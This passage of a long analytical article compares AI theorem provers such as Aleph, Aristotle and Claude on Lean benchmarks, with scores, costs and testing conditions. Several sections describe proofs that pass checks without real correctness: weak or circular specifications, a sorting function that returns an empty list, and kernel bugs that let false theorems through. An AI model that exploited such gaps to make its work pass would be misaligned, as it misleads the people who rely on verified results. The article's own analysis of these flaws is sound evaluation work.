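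The company did not name the model Aleph used or describe the other models' tools and budget. If Aleph used GPT-5.5, its planning and repeated attempts may have doubled the number of proofs. If it used a stronger model, part of the gap came from that model. Aristotle, also a specialised system, tied with the two GPT models, so specialisation did not guarantee a better result. With only 41 theorems, a few results either way would change the ratio considerably.

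Vals AI's *ProofBench* allows a more detailed comparison. Lean experts chose theorems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, wrote formal statements of them and had these reviewed again. Results are based on 100 theorems that Vals AI keeps private. Each language model receives each theorem in English and in Lean and has up to 40 turns to prove it. The model can search Mathlib and run Lean code to see the errors, but it has no internet access and can submit only one final proof.

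Aleph ran on Logical Intelligence's own servers, with web search switched off. Vals AI first used the limits in the company's scripts, $75 and 90 minutes per theorem, and Aleph proved 99 of the 100 theorems. Logical Intelligence then said it had meant to set higher limits. Vals AI repeated the test with limits of $500 and 24 hours, and Aleph proved all 100.

No other entrant had a second run, but the higher limits made a difference on only one theorem. It comes from Robin Hartshorne's textbook on algebraic geometry and establishes that when a surface cuts through a geometric shape, each piece of the intersection has exactly one dimension fewer than the shape. For example, a plane cuts the surface of a sphere in a circle. Aleph's proof cost $113 and took 69 minutes. Vals AI had also tried this theorem three more times under the original limits, and Aleph failed each time, so its later success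 was probably due to the extra money rather than luck.

These were some of the results on 29 October 2026:

| Entrant | Theorems proved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph | 100 | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
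| Gemini 4 Argon | 99 | $0.78 | 6 min 20 s |
| Aristotle | 86 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 | $1.44 | 8 min 40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February preview) | 26 | $0.78 | 14 min 49 s |

The systems worked under different conditions. Aleph and Aristotle could return a whole file with separate lemmas, while the language models had to fit everything inside one proof. Aristotle also had web access, which Vals AI could not switch off, and used it on 60 of the theorems. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the results, leaves Aristotle off its chart and notes that Aristotle runs in its own setup.

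### How much the agent adds

By October, Aleph had no measurable advantage over the best language models on ProofBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also proved every theorem, in less than a third of the time and for about a seventeenth of the price. The price comparison is rough, because Aleph's price is what Logical Intelligence charged Vals AI and the service isn't generally available. But the language models would still be cheaper if Aleph cost half as much.

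Aleph does seem to have reached 100 first. Vals AI's notes describe the Hartshorne theorem as one that Aristotle and Aleph had proved but no language model had. That must have been true when Vals AI tested Aleph, and this theorem was the specialised agents' only advantage over language models on this benchmark. Three Claude models now have perfect scores, so the description is out of date.

Progress in general-purpose models explains most of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 26 of the theorems, and the later Gemini 4 Argon proved 99 with the same tools and number of turns. Language models improved so much during 2026 that they no longer needed most of the planning that earlier ones required.

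These models could search a library, run their code, read the errors and try again, so each was already part of a simple agent. ProofBench therefore measures what Aleph's plans, lemmas and larger budget add to that basic loop. Without tools, the models would probably do much worse.

The low scores may also understate what the weaker models can prove, because many of them ran out of turns without submitting anything. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16, but nearly every proof it submitted was correct. Vals AI found that models often got stuck searching for a theorem that didn't exist, trying one name after another instead of changing their approach. An agent that detected this and made the model try something else could have raised such scores a lot, even if the model knew no more mathematics.

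Vals AI observed that the strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, tended to search for a specific lemma, confirm it in Lean and submit, with far fewer tool calls than most others. Aleph similarly used far fewer Lean checks in its last PutnamBench proofs.

Google's LEAP is still the clearest evidence that an agent can help. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 2025 Putnam problems without it and all twelve with it. Aleph's MathArena result is consistent with a large benefit from the agent in May, but doesn't show how much of the performance came from the agent rather than the model.

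Lean-eval can't settle the question either. Its makers aimed for problems that public models, and simple agents built on them, mostly couldn't solve, so the selection favours more elaborate agents. In Logical Intelligence's May comparison, Aleph solved 31 of 60 problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19, but people had guided Claude.

These results suggest that an agent helps most with theorems somewhat too long or too hard for its model to prove in one session. As models improve, they can prove more theorems directly, and the agent becomes useful on harder ones. An elaborate agent helped earlier models on ProofBench, but the best models of late 2026 no longer need one there. The hardest lean-eval problems still seem to require one.

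### Axiom Prover and Humanfia

Both leading entrants in November had proved theorems that would have looked far out of reach in May. One was the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. It states that any set in ordinary space that contains a line segment of length one in every direction must be fully three-dimensional, even if its volume is zero. Another was that an algorithm can multiply two *n*-digit numbers in roughly *n* log *n* steps.

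They had also both solved a problem that asks for a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a consistent way to describe the sphere with complex numbers. Mathematicians had asked since the 1940s whether one exists, and the question was still open in 2025. Humanfia's solution built on an existing Lean project about the problem. Lean-eval's rule was that problems should usually have known proofs, which allowed a few at the edge of current research.

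Axiom Math left the notes on its hardest proofs blank, so they don't explain how its prover found those proofs. Humanfia described its system in more detail. A program called Lean Option Tree starts several sessions of general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The sessions split the theorem into smaller statements, then split those again where necessary. Each statement is fixed once it is agreed, so different sessions can work on different parts without changing the goal. Lean-eval's checker tests every step.

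This is close to the public description of Aleph, with its recursive splitting and parallel proofs. Humanfia's work is good evidence that the approach remains useful with much stronger models, although it doesn't show whether Aleph's version is better or worse. The difference from ProofBench is that these proofs can be too long for any model to write in 40 turns. Humanfia's proof of John Pardon's 2013 theorem about the possible symmetries of three-dimensional spaces fills 5,271 Lean files and took almost three hours to check on a computer like the one lean-eval uses.

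In December 2025, Kevin Buzzard thought Lean was still a long way from being able to express the main intermediate results of a thirty-year-old thesis. Pardon's proof is newer than that thesis, and Humanfia's agents had to state and prove the intermediate results in Pardon's proof to complete their own. The agents can now build much of the missing theory themselves.

People still contributed to these proofs. For several of them, Humanfia gave its agents a starting package with notes on the route to follow, relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. For Pardon's theorem, people also chose which outside code the agents could use. The team calls the proofs fully machine-written, which is compatible with this help but suggests that the agents worked more independently than they did. Under the standard in Aleph's notes, suggesting a route would count as human intervention.

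Later entrants could also import more existing work, because the current lean-eval rules allow Lean Pool, a collection of other Lean projects, as well as libraries for finite groups and algebraic geometry. Humanfia used Lean Pool's project on Brouwer's theorem in its proof of Pardon's result. In May, Aleph had to prove Brouwer's theorem itself. Comparing Aleph's 43 solutions with Humanfia's 262 would therefore combine the effects of better models, more time and a larger library.

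Entry names on the leaderboard can also be misleading. Humanfia's entry appears as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", with the team's name misspelled, but many of its proofs came from the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The team said it had kept an old label for consistency and had asked for it to be changed.

In June, lean-eval's list included a theorem about the Riemann hypothesis, but it stated only that the hypothesis is equivalent to a certain inequality about the divisors of whole numbers. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, produced a Lean proof of the hypothesis itself. Novaknown reported that machines verified the proof even though no human had read it.

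## The two software tests: VeriSoftBench and Verina

VeriSoftBench and Verina are closer to Logical Intelligence's business than any test of mathematics. Aleph scored 94% on VeriSoftBench and 100% on Verina, but the meaning of these scores depends on which tasks they cover and what help the provers had.

### How proofs about programs differ

Mathlib already covers the integers, polynomials and continuous functions that appear in Putnam problems. But a theorem about a compiler involves a specific programming language, a specific set of machine instructions and a specific translation between them. The compiler's developers had to define these themselves, and a language model may never have seen a proof that uses their definitions.

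*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference by counting the definitions and lemmas that an average theorem depends on, directly or through other definitions.

| Benchmark | From the project, direct | From the project, direct and indirect | From libraries, direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Verina | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| VeriSoftBench | 11.6 | 37.9 | 11.2 |

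The dependencies also form chains in which each definition builds on the one before. About half of VeriSoftBench's theorems have chains at least five links long.

Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that proofs about programs also tend to be uneven in difficulty. The program's structure often determines the outline of the proof, and many of the resulting claims are routine. But a few depend on a fact that appears in neither the program nor its specification, and the whole proof can fail without it.

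Suppose we want to prove that a program returns the sum of a list, and the program keeps a running total that starts at 0. The natural method is induction, where we assume that the program works on shorter lists and then show that it works on a list with one more element. But if the first element is 7, the running total is already 7 when the program reaches the rest of the list. The assumption covers only totals that start at 0, so it doesn't apply here.

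The solution is to prove the more general claim that if the running total starts at *t*, the program returns *t* plus the sum of the list. Induction now works because the assumption also covers a total of 7, and setting *t* = 0 gives the original claim. Finding the right generalisation is easy here but can be very hard for a program with several nested loops.

### What VeriSoftBench asks

Xin and colleagues released VeriSoftBench in February 2026. Its 500 theorems come from 23 public Lean projects, and almost half are from four of them: ArkLib, Clean, lean-mlir and capless-lean. ArkLib verifies cryptographic proof systems, and Logical Intelligence says Aleph has contributed proofs to it. Clean is a language for describing the circuits that such systems use. Lean-mlir concerns a compiler's internal language, and capless-lean concerns a type system.

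The projects already contained complete proofs of all 500 theorems, so VeriSoftBench shouldn't have PutnamBench's problem with false formal statements. Xin and colleagues dropped theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove by itself, and chose the rest to vary in proof length and number of dependencies.

Xin and colleagues supplied each project's material in two ways. With full-repository context, a model receives every definition and lemma statement in the project's other files. With curated context, it receives only those that the known proof uses, plus any definitions they rely on. Both versions leave out the proofs. Curated context is a substantial hint, since an engineer with an unproved theorem wouldn't know which lemmas its proof will need. The researchers included it to separate the difficulty of finding the right material from the difficulty of using it.

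The two largest projects average 2.9 million tokens of full context, more than the models could process at once. For these, the researchers included the curated material first, then filled the remaining space with other parts of the project.

### A task about two ways to run a program

One sample task on the VeriSoftBench website comes from a course on verified compilers. It concerns a toy programming language with two definitions of what running a program means.

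```
theorem cexec_to_reds (s s' : store) (c : com) :
  cexec s c s' →                -- if running c turns s into s'
  star red (c, s) (.SKIP, s')   -- then single steps also lead to s'
```

Here `c` is a program, and `s` and `s'` hold the values of its variables before and after the run. `cexec` relates the start of a run directly to its end. `red` describes a single step, and `star red` means any number of steps. `SKIP` is the command that does nothing, so a program that has reached `SKIP` has finished.

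If the program *x* := 1; *y* := *x* + 1 starts with both variables at 0, then under `cexec` it ends with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Under `red`, the program first sets *x* to 1, then moves on to the second command, then sets *y* to 2. The theorem is that whenever `cexec` gives a final result, the single steps reach the same one.

A proof can take each kind of command in turn. When one command follows another, induction provides the steps that run the first command by itself, but the proof needs steps that run it with the second command still to run. A helper lemma can supply these by showing that any steps a command can take alone, it can also take when another command comes after it.

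The lemma is simple, but it is about this toy language, so Mathlib is no help. In the main version of VeriSoftBench, the prover also can't see lemmas from earlier in the theorem's own file. If the helper lemma had appeared there, the prover would still have to rediscover it.

### The main results

Xin and colleagues let each general-purpose model write eight proofs per task and repair each one up to three times using Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had eight attempts without repairs.

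| Model | Curated context | Full-repository context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

One of the researchers' three conclusions is that skill at Mathlib-style mathematics transfers poorly to software projects. Goedel-Prover-V2 had done well on the miniF2F competition problems but solved hardly any of these tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the cause, which could include the unfamiliar definitions, the long chains or the small number of attempts. GPT-5.2, which Aleph used for its later PutnamBench solutions, also solved only about one in eight of these tasks without an agent like Aleph.

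Long chains of dependencies also make a theorem harder. With curated context, Gemini solved 38.0% of theorems with chains of one to three links, 25.5% with four to six and 21.1% with seven or more. All three rates are below Gemini's overall score of 41.0%, so they can't come from the same count. But a separate analysis supports the trend. Success had a correlation of −0.36 with chain length and only −0.25 with the length of the known proof, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The relationship with chain length also held within individual projects, though more weakly.

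Their third conclusion is that choosing the right context helps, but much less than one might expect. Gemini gained 6.2 percentage points from curated context and still failed on 59% of the tasks. Curated context can also leave out useful material. For example, one theorem concerns converting a value to a 32-bit number, and the full repository contains a similar theorem for 64 bits that a model could use as a pattern. Curated context omits the 64-bit theorem because the known proof doesn't use it.

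In about half of Gemini's failed tasks, the first error was a reference to a name that didn't exist in the project. Vals AI saw models make the same kind of mistake on ProofBench. An agent that can search the project's files can look up names instead of guessing, so this test probably underestimated what the models could do with better tools.

### The 100 tasks behind Aleph's 94%

Aleph's score covers 100 of the 500 tasks. Xin and colleagues created this subset to test Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, which works inside a compiled Lean project and required a particular version of Mathlib. They chose tasks for their compatibility with this version rather than their difficulty, and adapted some by hand. This work was too laborious to do for all 500.

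The subset was also easier because Aristotle could see helper lemmas that the main test hides, including any that the known proof uses. The researchers left in the statements of lemmas that came earlier in each theorem's file because removing them would have meant restructuring and recompiling the projects.

Aristotle solved 69 tasks under these conditions, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 65 with the same material. The two figures are reasonably comparable, although Aristotle also had a compiled project and its own search procedure. Gemini's results on different versions of the test show how much the conditions matter:

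| Tasks | Context | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | Full repository | 34.8% |
| The 100 | Full repository | 41% |
| The 100 | Full repository and earlier lemmas from the same file | 65% |

The choice of tasks added about six points and the extra lemmas added another 24, so Aleph's 94% is not an estimate of what it would score on the whole benchmark.

It is unclear whether Aleph had exactly the same conditions as its rivals. Logical Intelligence says the VeriSoftBench figures come from an official leaderboard, but its May posts don't mention the context Aleph was given, the number of attempts, the cost or the language model. Aleph probably had the earlier lemmas too, because they are part of the 100-task version. Its 25-point lead over Aristotle could come from a better agent, a newer model, a larger budget or some combination of these.

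Later results suggest that the language model mattered a lot. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran the same 100 tasks with general-purpose coding agents, in restricted environments where the agents could not access the projects' original proofs.

| Coding agent | Model and effort setting | Tasks solved | With standard axioms only | Total cost |
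|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, very high | 100 | 89 | $135 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, low | 99 | 87 | $101 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5, low | 96 | 89 | $157 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 97 | 86 | $68 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 | 82 | $69 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 67 | 61 | $45 |

By October, a general coding agent could beat Aleph's May score for about a dollar per task. With Lwin's own framework, which adds Lean search tools and an independent review of each proof, each of the five Claude Code and Codex setups solved 100 tasks, and OpenCode solved 70. The framework also solved all 672 PutnamBench problems for $3,169, about an eighteenth of what Aleph's run seems to have cost.

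The last two rows of the table show that the agent matters as well. Codex and OpenCode used the same model at the same effort setting, but Codex solved 26 more tasks. That gap is about as large as Aleph's lead over Aristotle.

Lwin's stricter count is lower because some lemmas in the source projects depend on `sorry` or on `native_decide`, the shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler. Under the benchmark's rules, a prover can use these lemmas and still get credit, so a solved task may depend on a lemma that nobody has proved. Logical Intelligence has not published a strict count for Aleph, so its 94 should not be compared with the 82 to 89 that Claude Code and Codex achieved on the stricter count.

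The full benchmark has fewer recent results, partly because its projects use different versions of Lean. *VeriBase* (2026), which presents a system that builds lemma libraries for software proofs, kept 283 of the 500 tasks after bringing them to a common version. Lwin did not run the full set and leaves open whether it is as close to solved as the 100-task subset.

### Verina's three jobs

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents 189 small, self-contained programming tasks in Lean. The researchers translated 108 basic tasks from Dafny, an older verification language, and took 81 more advanced ones from students in a course on program verification. Each task has a description in English, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of tests.

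One task is to remove the element at position *k* from a list of integers. Lean counts positions from 0, so removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification starts with a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. Here, *k* must be less than the length of the list. A postcondition then sets out what must be true of the result. It has three parts, and each one rules out a different mistake:

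| Requirement | A wrong result that it rules out |
|---|---|
| The result is one element shorter | [1, 2, 4] |
| Elements before position *k* stay the same | [2, 2, 4, 5] |
| Later elements move one place to the left | [1, 2, 4, 4] |

Verina uses this material to test three separate jobs:

- **Writing the code.** The model writes the program from the English description, and Verina runs it on the tests.
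- **Writing the specification.** The model writes the precondition and postcondition, and Verina compares them with the reference version, mainly by testing. For example, a precondition that *k* is less than the length minus one is too strict, because it excludes the last element. One that *k* is less than the length plus one is too loose, because it allows a position beyond the end.
- **Proving that the code meets the specification.** The model receives both and writes a proof that covers every list and every valid *k*. Lean checks it.

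A tester can also combine the jobs, but a model that writes the program and the specification together could define a correct result as whatever the program returns. The proof would then be trivial, much like the circular answers that PutnamBench's `solution` definitions allow. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues have the model write the program and the specification independently.

Proofs were by far the hardest task for the nine language models tested on Verina in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, getting 61.4% of programs, 51.0% of specifications and 3.6% of proofs correct with one attempt at each task. When it used Lean's error messages to revise its proofs over 64 rounds, it reached 22.2% on the basic tasks but only 6.2% on the advanced ones.

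### What the 100% refers to

A Verina score means little unless the reader knows which task it covers. Aristotle's 96.8% is for proof generation, and Shanker (2025) announced it for Harmonic on the Lean forum on 3 December 2025, in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Aristotle received the reference programs and specifications and had to prove or disprove that each program met its specification. It proved 160 of the 189 statements and disproved 23, for a total of 183, or 96.8%. Counting only proofs, its score would be 84.7%.

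Counting a disproof as a success is reasonable, since no prover can prove a false statement. Harmonic describes a program that finds the *k* most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle tested it with the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and *k* = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the specification breaks ties in favour of the number that appears first, so 4 has to come before 1. The program evidently breaks the tie another way. Harmonic describes this in one place as a bug in the algorithm and in another as a badly stated postcondition. The disproof shows that the program doesn't meet the specification, but a person has to decide which one to change.

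Other researchers found faults too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report six faulty entries in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and AI agents in *WybeCoder* (2026) proved that 12 specifications were impossible to meet. These counts measure different things, and Verina's maintainers have since corrected some of the errors that Sosso and colleagues' tests exposed. Sosso and colleagues also ran Aristotle themselves. It proved 132 of the 183 entries they considered correct, well below Harmonic's result. Numina-Lean-Agent, which is built on Claude Code, proved 159.

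Aleph's 100% almost certainly refers to proofs as well, because Logical Intelligence lists it alongside Aristotle's 96.8%. Aleph may have proved or disproved every statement in the original version, or proved every statement in a corrected one. The company has not specified which, and its posts don't include the number of tasks or a separate count of disproofs.

Verina has no leaderboard, so Logical Intelligence relies on confirmation from the benchmark's creators. Its post of 20 May describes the results as "confirmed independently by benchmark authors", and its post of 14 May says they also confirmed Aleph's first place. The company doesn't explain what they checked. Verifying the proofs would have been easy, since anyone with the files can run them through Lean. Confirming first place is harder, because without a leaderboard Verina's creators could compare Aleph only with results they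 knew about.

Other systems have since matched the score. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon agent that runs on Claude Fable 5 and resolved all 189 tasks by proof or disproof. Yao and colleagues' agent, CoCo-Prover, found accepted proofs for all 189. That would be impossible if any of the statements were still false, so Yao and colleagues must have used a corrected version.

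CoCo-Prover's result is also good evidence that an agent can make up for a weaker model. It solved every task with the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about $80 in total, while DeepSeek's own coding agent solved 58.2% with the same model. CoCo-Prover tries Lean's automation first and uses the language model for harder steps. It can also propose a helper lemma and reuse it in several places. In a smaller test on 30 problems from three benchmarks, switching off these lemmas raised the cost by 42% and reduced the number solved from 30 to 27. Aleph also splits theorems into lemmas, so the result supports that part of its design, though Yao and colleagues did not test Aleph.

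### What a perfect Verina score leaves untested

A prover can score 100% on Verina's proof task without writing a program or a specification. The programs are also small, as half of the reference programs have nine lines or fewer and the longest has 38. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks don't fully represent real verification projects, and that models may have seen many of the underlying problems before.

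Verina proofs also tend to be simpler. Xin and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's successful proofs on both benchmarks and found that 13% of the Verina proofs consisted of a single call to Lean's automation, while none of the VeriSoftBench proofs did. They also found that 38% of the Verina proofs split into cases or used induction, compared with 71% for VeriSoftBench.

A perfect score can also hide specifications that are too weak. If the specification for removing an element lacked its third requirement, a program that returned [1, 2, 4, 4] would satisfy it, and a prover could prove the faulty program correct.

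Sosso and colleagues measured how often this kind of error escapes notice on CLEVER, a similar benchmark of 161 programming tasks. They found faults in about half of its reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted their findings. They then had Claude try to write a program for each faulty specification and prove the program correct. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 specifications that their faults had made weaker, but on 21 of the 64 with other faults.

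Tasks like the one about removing an element, which uses Lean's unlimited integers, also leave out ordinary computer arithmetic. In many programs, a number has to fit into a fixed amount of memory. Averaging two numbers by adding them and dividing by 2 always works with unlimited integers. But unsigned 32-bit numbers only go up to 4,294,967,295, so adding 3 billion to 3 billion overflows, even though the average would fit.

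Ganguly and colleagues built a test called AEGIS around such details. AI agents write solutions to programming problems in Rust, a language for systems software, and a tool translates them into Lean. The translation preserves overflow, failed operations and changes to memory, so proofs must account for them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%, with 30 minutes for each. That figure is not quite a success rate, because AEGIS includes some deliberately false statements, which a prover can only disprove. Even so, these tasks are much harder than Verina for the same agent.

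### Newer tests

Two other recent benchmarks require agents to write more than proofs. *Vero* (2026) contains 43 software projects, each with several connected files. In its main version, an agent has to write both the code and the proofs. *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, gives agents 452 Python programs. They have to translate each one into Lean, decide which theorems would show that it is correct, and prove them.

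*AlgoVeri* is closer to Verina but uses well-known algorithms. Zhao, Yang and colleagues wrote matching specifications for 77 of them in Lean and two other verification languages.

The table lists the highest scores in these studies, along with those for the two benchmarks from Aleph's announcement.

| Test | What the AI writes | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | Proof | 189 of 189 |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 tasks | Proof | 100 of 100 |
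| VeriSoftBench, all 500 tasks | Proof | 41.0% (February 2026) |
| AlgoVeri | Proof | 72 of 77 |
| AEGIS | Proof | 1,054 of 2,000 proved |
| Vero | Code and proof | 27 of 43 |
| VeriBench | Code, theorems and proof | 0.42 out of 1 |

Logical Intelligence's May announcements include none of the last four tests.

On Vero, the strongest agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. Every setup failed to complete the same ten projects. The agents had trouble finding facts that several proofs could share, building reusable lemmas and keeping all the files consistent. Most of these problems don't arise in a VeriSoftBench task, because the project already exists and only one proof is missing.

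Yao and colleagues ran a version of Vero in which the agent is given the code and writes only the proofs. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, CoCo-Prover completed 26 of the 43 projects, and Google's own coding agent completed three. On Verina, with the same model, CoCo-Prover scored 98.4% and Google's agent scored 87.8%. An agent's design can therefore matter much more on whole projects than on short, separate tasks. A test like Vero would be a good way to check whether Aleph still has an advantage over ordinary coding agents.

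In an earlier version of *VeriBench*, with 113 tasks, the main obstacle was writing valid Lean, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code compiled for only 12.5% of the tasks. In the newer version, agents can revise their work using Lean's feedback, and choosing what to prove is at least as serious a problem.

The launch page for Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* includes a Python function that adds two integers. An agent could translate the function into Lean and prove that adding 1 and 2 gives 3. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would cover only one pair of numbers. Miranda and colleagues therefore measure how much of a reference set of theorems the agent's own theorems cover. A language model rates this coverage, and its ratings agree fairly well with those of five people.

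The final score is the geometric mean of five factors: whether the code compiles, whether the proofs are complete, how well the theorems cover the reference set, and two checks on the reference solution itself. A low value on any one factor therefore lowers the final score. If a task scored 1 on four factors and 0.11 on coverage, its final score would be 0.11 to the power of one fifth, or about 0.64.

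Codex scored 0.42 overall, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. None exceeded 0.11 on coverage. Even their valid proofs left out most of what the reference theorems establish about the programs.

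## What a checked proof says about real software

Agents that can prove every theorem on Verina still choose weak theorems on VeriBench, and outside a benchmark nobody supplies the right theorem in advance. This matters for Logical Intelligence's claim in May that formally verified code generation was "a practical reality" for software that runs critical infrastructure. The four scores it cited almost certainly all measure proving theorems, not writing programs. Part of the claim has better evidence, but most of that evidence comes from other companies' systems.

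### From a requirement to a running program

In explaining formal verification for code generation, Logical Intelligence separates the specification, the code and the proof that connects them, and calls the resulting guarantee "narrower than people sometimes assume". A full account also has to include what someone wanted the program to do and the machine that runs it.

| Step | For a sorting program | Who or what does the work | What checks it |
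|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement in words | "Sort these numbers" | People | People |
| Specification in Lean | The result is in order and has the same elements | People, sometimes with AI | People |
| Model of the code in Lean | A Lean version of the program | A translation tool, or whoever writes the program in Lean | Mostly tests |
| Proof | Every result of the model meets the specification | Aleph | The kernel |
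| Running program | Machine code on a processor | The compiler and the hardware | Mostly tests |

Almost all of Aleph's published results are about the proof, and the proof is the only step the kernel checks. If Aleph translates a theorem from English, someone has to check the translation. For many systems, translating the requirements into Lean is the hard part. In its post on PutnamBench, Logical Intelligence writes that Aleph can help with critical systems "once real-world requirements can be translated with high fidelity to Lean".

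### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest, and specifies only that the result must be in order. This Lean function meets the specification:

```
def badSort (xs : List Int) : List Int := []   -- ignore the input

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Int) :
  (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=   -- no element exceeds a later one
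  List.Pairwise.nil                  -- true of any empty list
```

An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof. The specification needs another requirement, and some obvious candidates are still too weak. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], they allow these results:

| Requirement in addition to order | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
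| None | [] |
| Same length as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Same values, ignoring repeats | [1, 2, 3] |
| Same elements, each the same number of times | None |

In Lean, the last requirement is `(badSort xs).Perm xs`, which means the result is a rearrangement of the input. Only [1, 1, 2, 3] is both in order and a rearrangement of [3, 1, 2, 1]. Together, the two requirements allow only one result for each list of whole numbers, so `badSort` fails.

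Even this specification leaves out things a user might care about. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found one in order would meet the specification, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion arrangements. If the list contains payments sorted by date, two payments from the same day can come out in either order, although an accountant may want to keep the original order. An engineer can add requirements for speed and ties, but has to think of them first. Lean also can't check whether the user wanted the largest number at the top.

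Sorting is so familiar that these gaps are easy to spot. PutnamBench's corrected statements show that experts make such mistakes even with an official English version to compare against, which most software doesn't have. Trying to prove a deliberately bad program correct, as with `badSort`, is an easy way to find some of these mistakes.

### Aleph's proofs about Rust code

Most production software isn't written in Lean, so someone has to produce a Lean model of it. The most detailed outside account of Aleph doing this kind of work is *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), from the verification company Runtime Verification. It describes work funded by the Ethereum Foundation on Rust code for cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly, the same general purpose as Ligero's.

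One of their examples comes from Plonky3, a toolkit for building such proofs. The method repeatedly shrinks a large problem, and a short function calculates how many times to halve it in each round. If the problem has size 2¹⁰, the target is 2⁴ and the limit is three halvings per round, the function returns 3 and the next size is 2⁷. If more data has to be added at size 2⁸, the function returns 2 so that the round stops there.

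A tool called Hax translated the function into Lean. People then wrote six theorems about it, and in February 2026 Aleph proved two that still had `sorry` in place of a proof. The first is that the result never exceeds the limit per round, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the target. Aleph split the work into small lemmas about how the translated code handles errors and comparisons. It also found that the first theorem didn't need one of its assumptions.

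Both theorems are useful, but they have the same weakness as the first sorting specification. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, though the problem would then never shrink. A function that always crashed would also satisfy both, because the theorems apply only when the function returns a result. The second theorem, as Klaus and colleagues print it, also covers only rounds with no further data waiting to join, a restriction that their English description omits. The code suggests that the bound also holds when more data is waiting, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Four of the six theorems were still unproved in May.

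The translation from Rust to Lean is another possible source of error. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found cases where Hax's output behaves differently from the original Rust. They therefore used Hax only on simple functions, where they consider it reliable. Aeneas, the other translation tool they used, couldn't handle a general-purpose function in Plonky3, so the team rewrote the function's core for 64-bit numbers and verified the rewritten version. They judge the two versions equivalent, but they couldn't check this in Lean because they had no Lean translation of the original.

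Klaus and colleagues found that Aleph and Harmonic's Aristotle did well on branching code, simple arithmetic and routine steps. People still had to choose the specifications, work out what stays true on each pass through a loop, and decide what to assume about outside software. The AI provers saved time but "did not change the fundamental shape of the verification effort".

That conclusion rests on two finished theorems and some informal experiments, and provers have improved a lot since February. Finding facts about loops is partly a search problem, so stronger models should do it better. Choosing a specification is different because it depends on what people want.

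Some teams avoid translation altogether. Amazon's engineers verified a Lean model of Cedar, a language for access rules, while a separate Rust version ran in production. They tested whether the two versions agreed, according to an account quoted in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, a November 2026 overview by the programming-languages researcher Fonseca. Testing can miss differences, but it lets engineers keep their existing Rust code.

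### Extra axioms and bugs in the kernel

Lean's kernel can accept a theorem that depends on an unjustified assumption. The Lean reference manual warns that the tick marks beside a theorem in the editor appear even if one of its lemmas contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists such gaps and any added axioms.

Extra axioms are sometimes reasonable. An engineer verifying an online shop might assume that the bank's software never charges twice for the same order. But if it does charge twice, a theorem that customers pay only once won't protect them. And if the axiom contradicts something else in the project, Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

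The kernel itself had several bugs in 2026. A separate bug in the compiler affected only proofs that use the `native_decide` shortcut.

| Date of fix or report (2026) | Fault | Could comparator be fooled? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Malicious code running alongside the kernel could get a false theorem accepted | No |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types | Yes |
| September | Compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own definition | Not if it allows only the standard axioms |

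Patrick Hulin found the first of these with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

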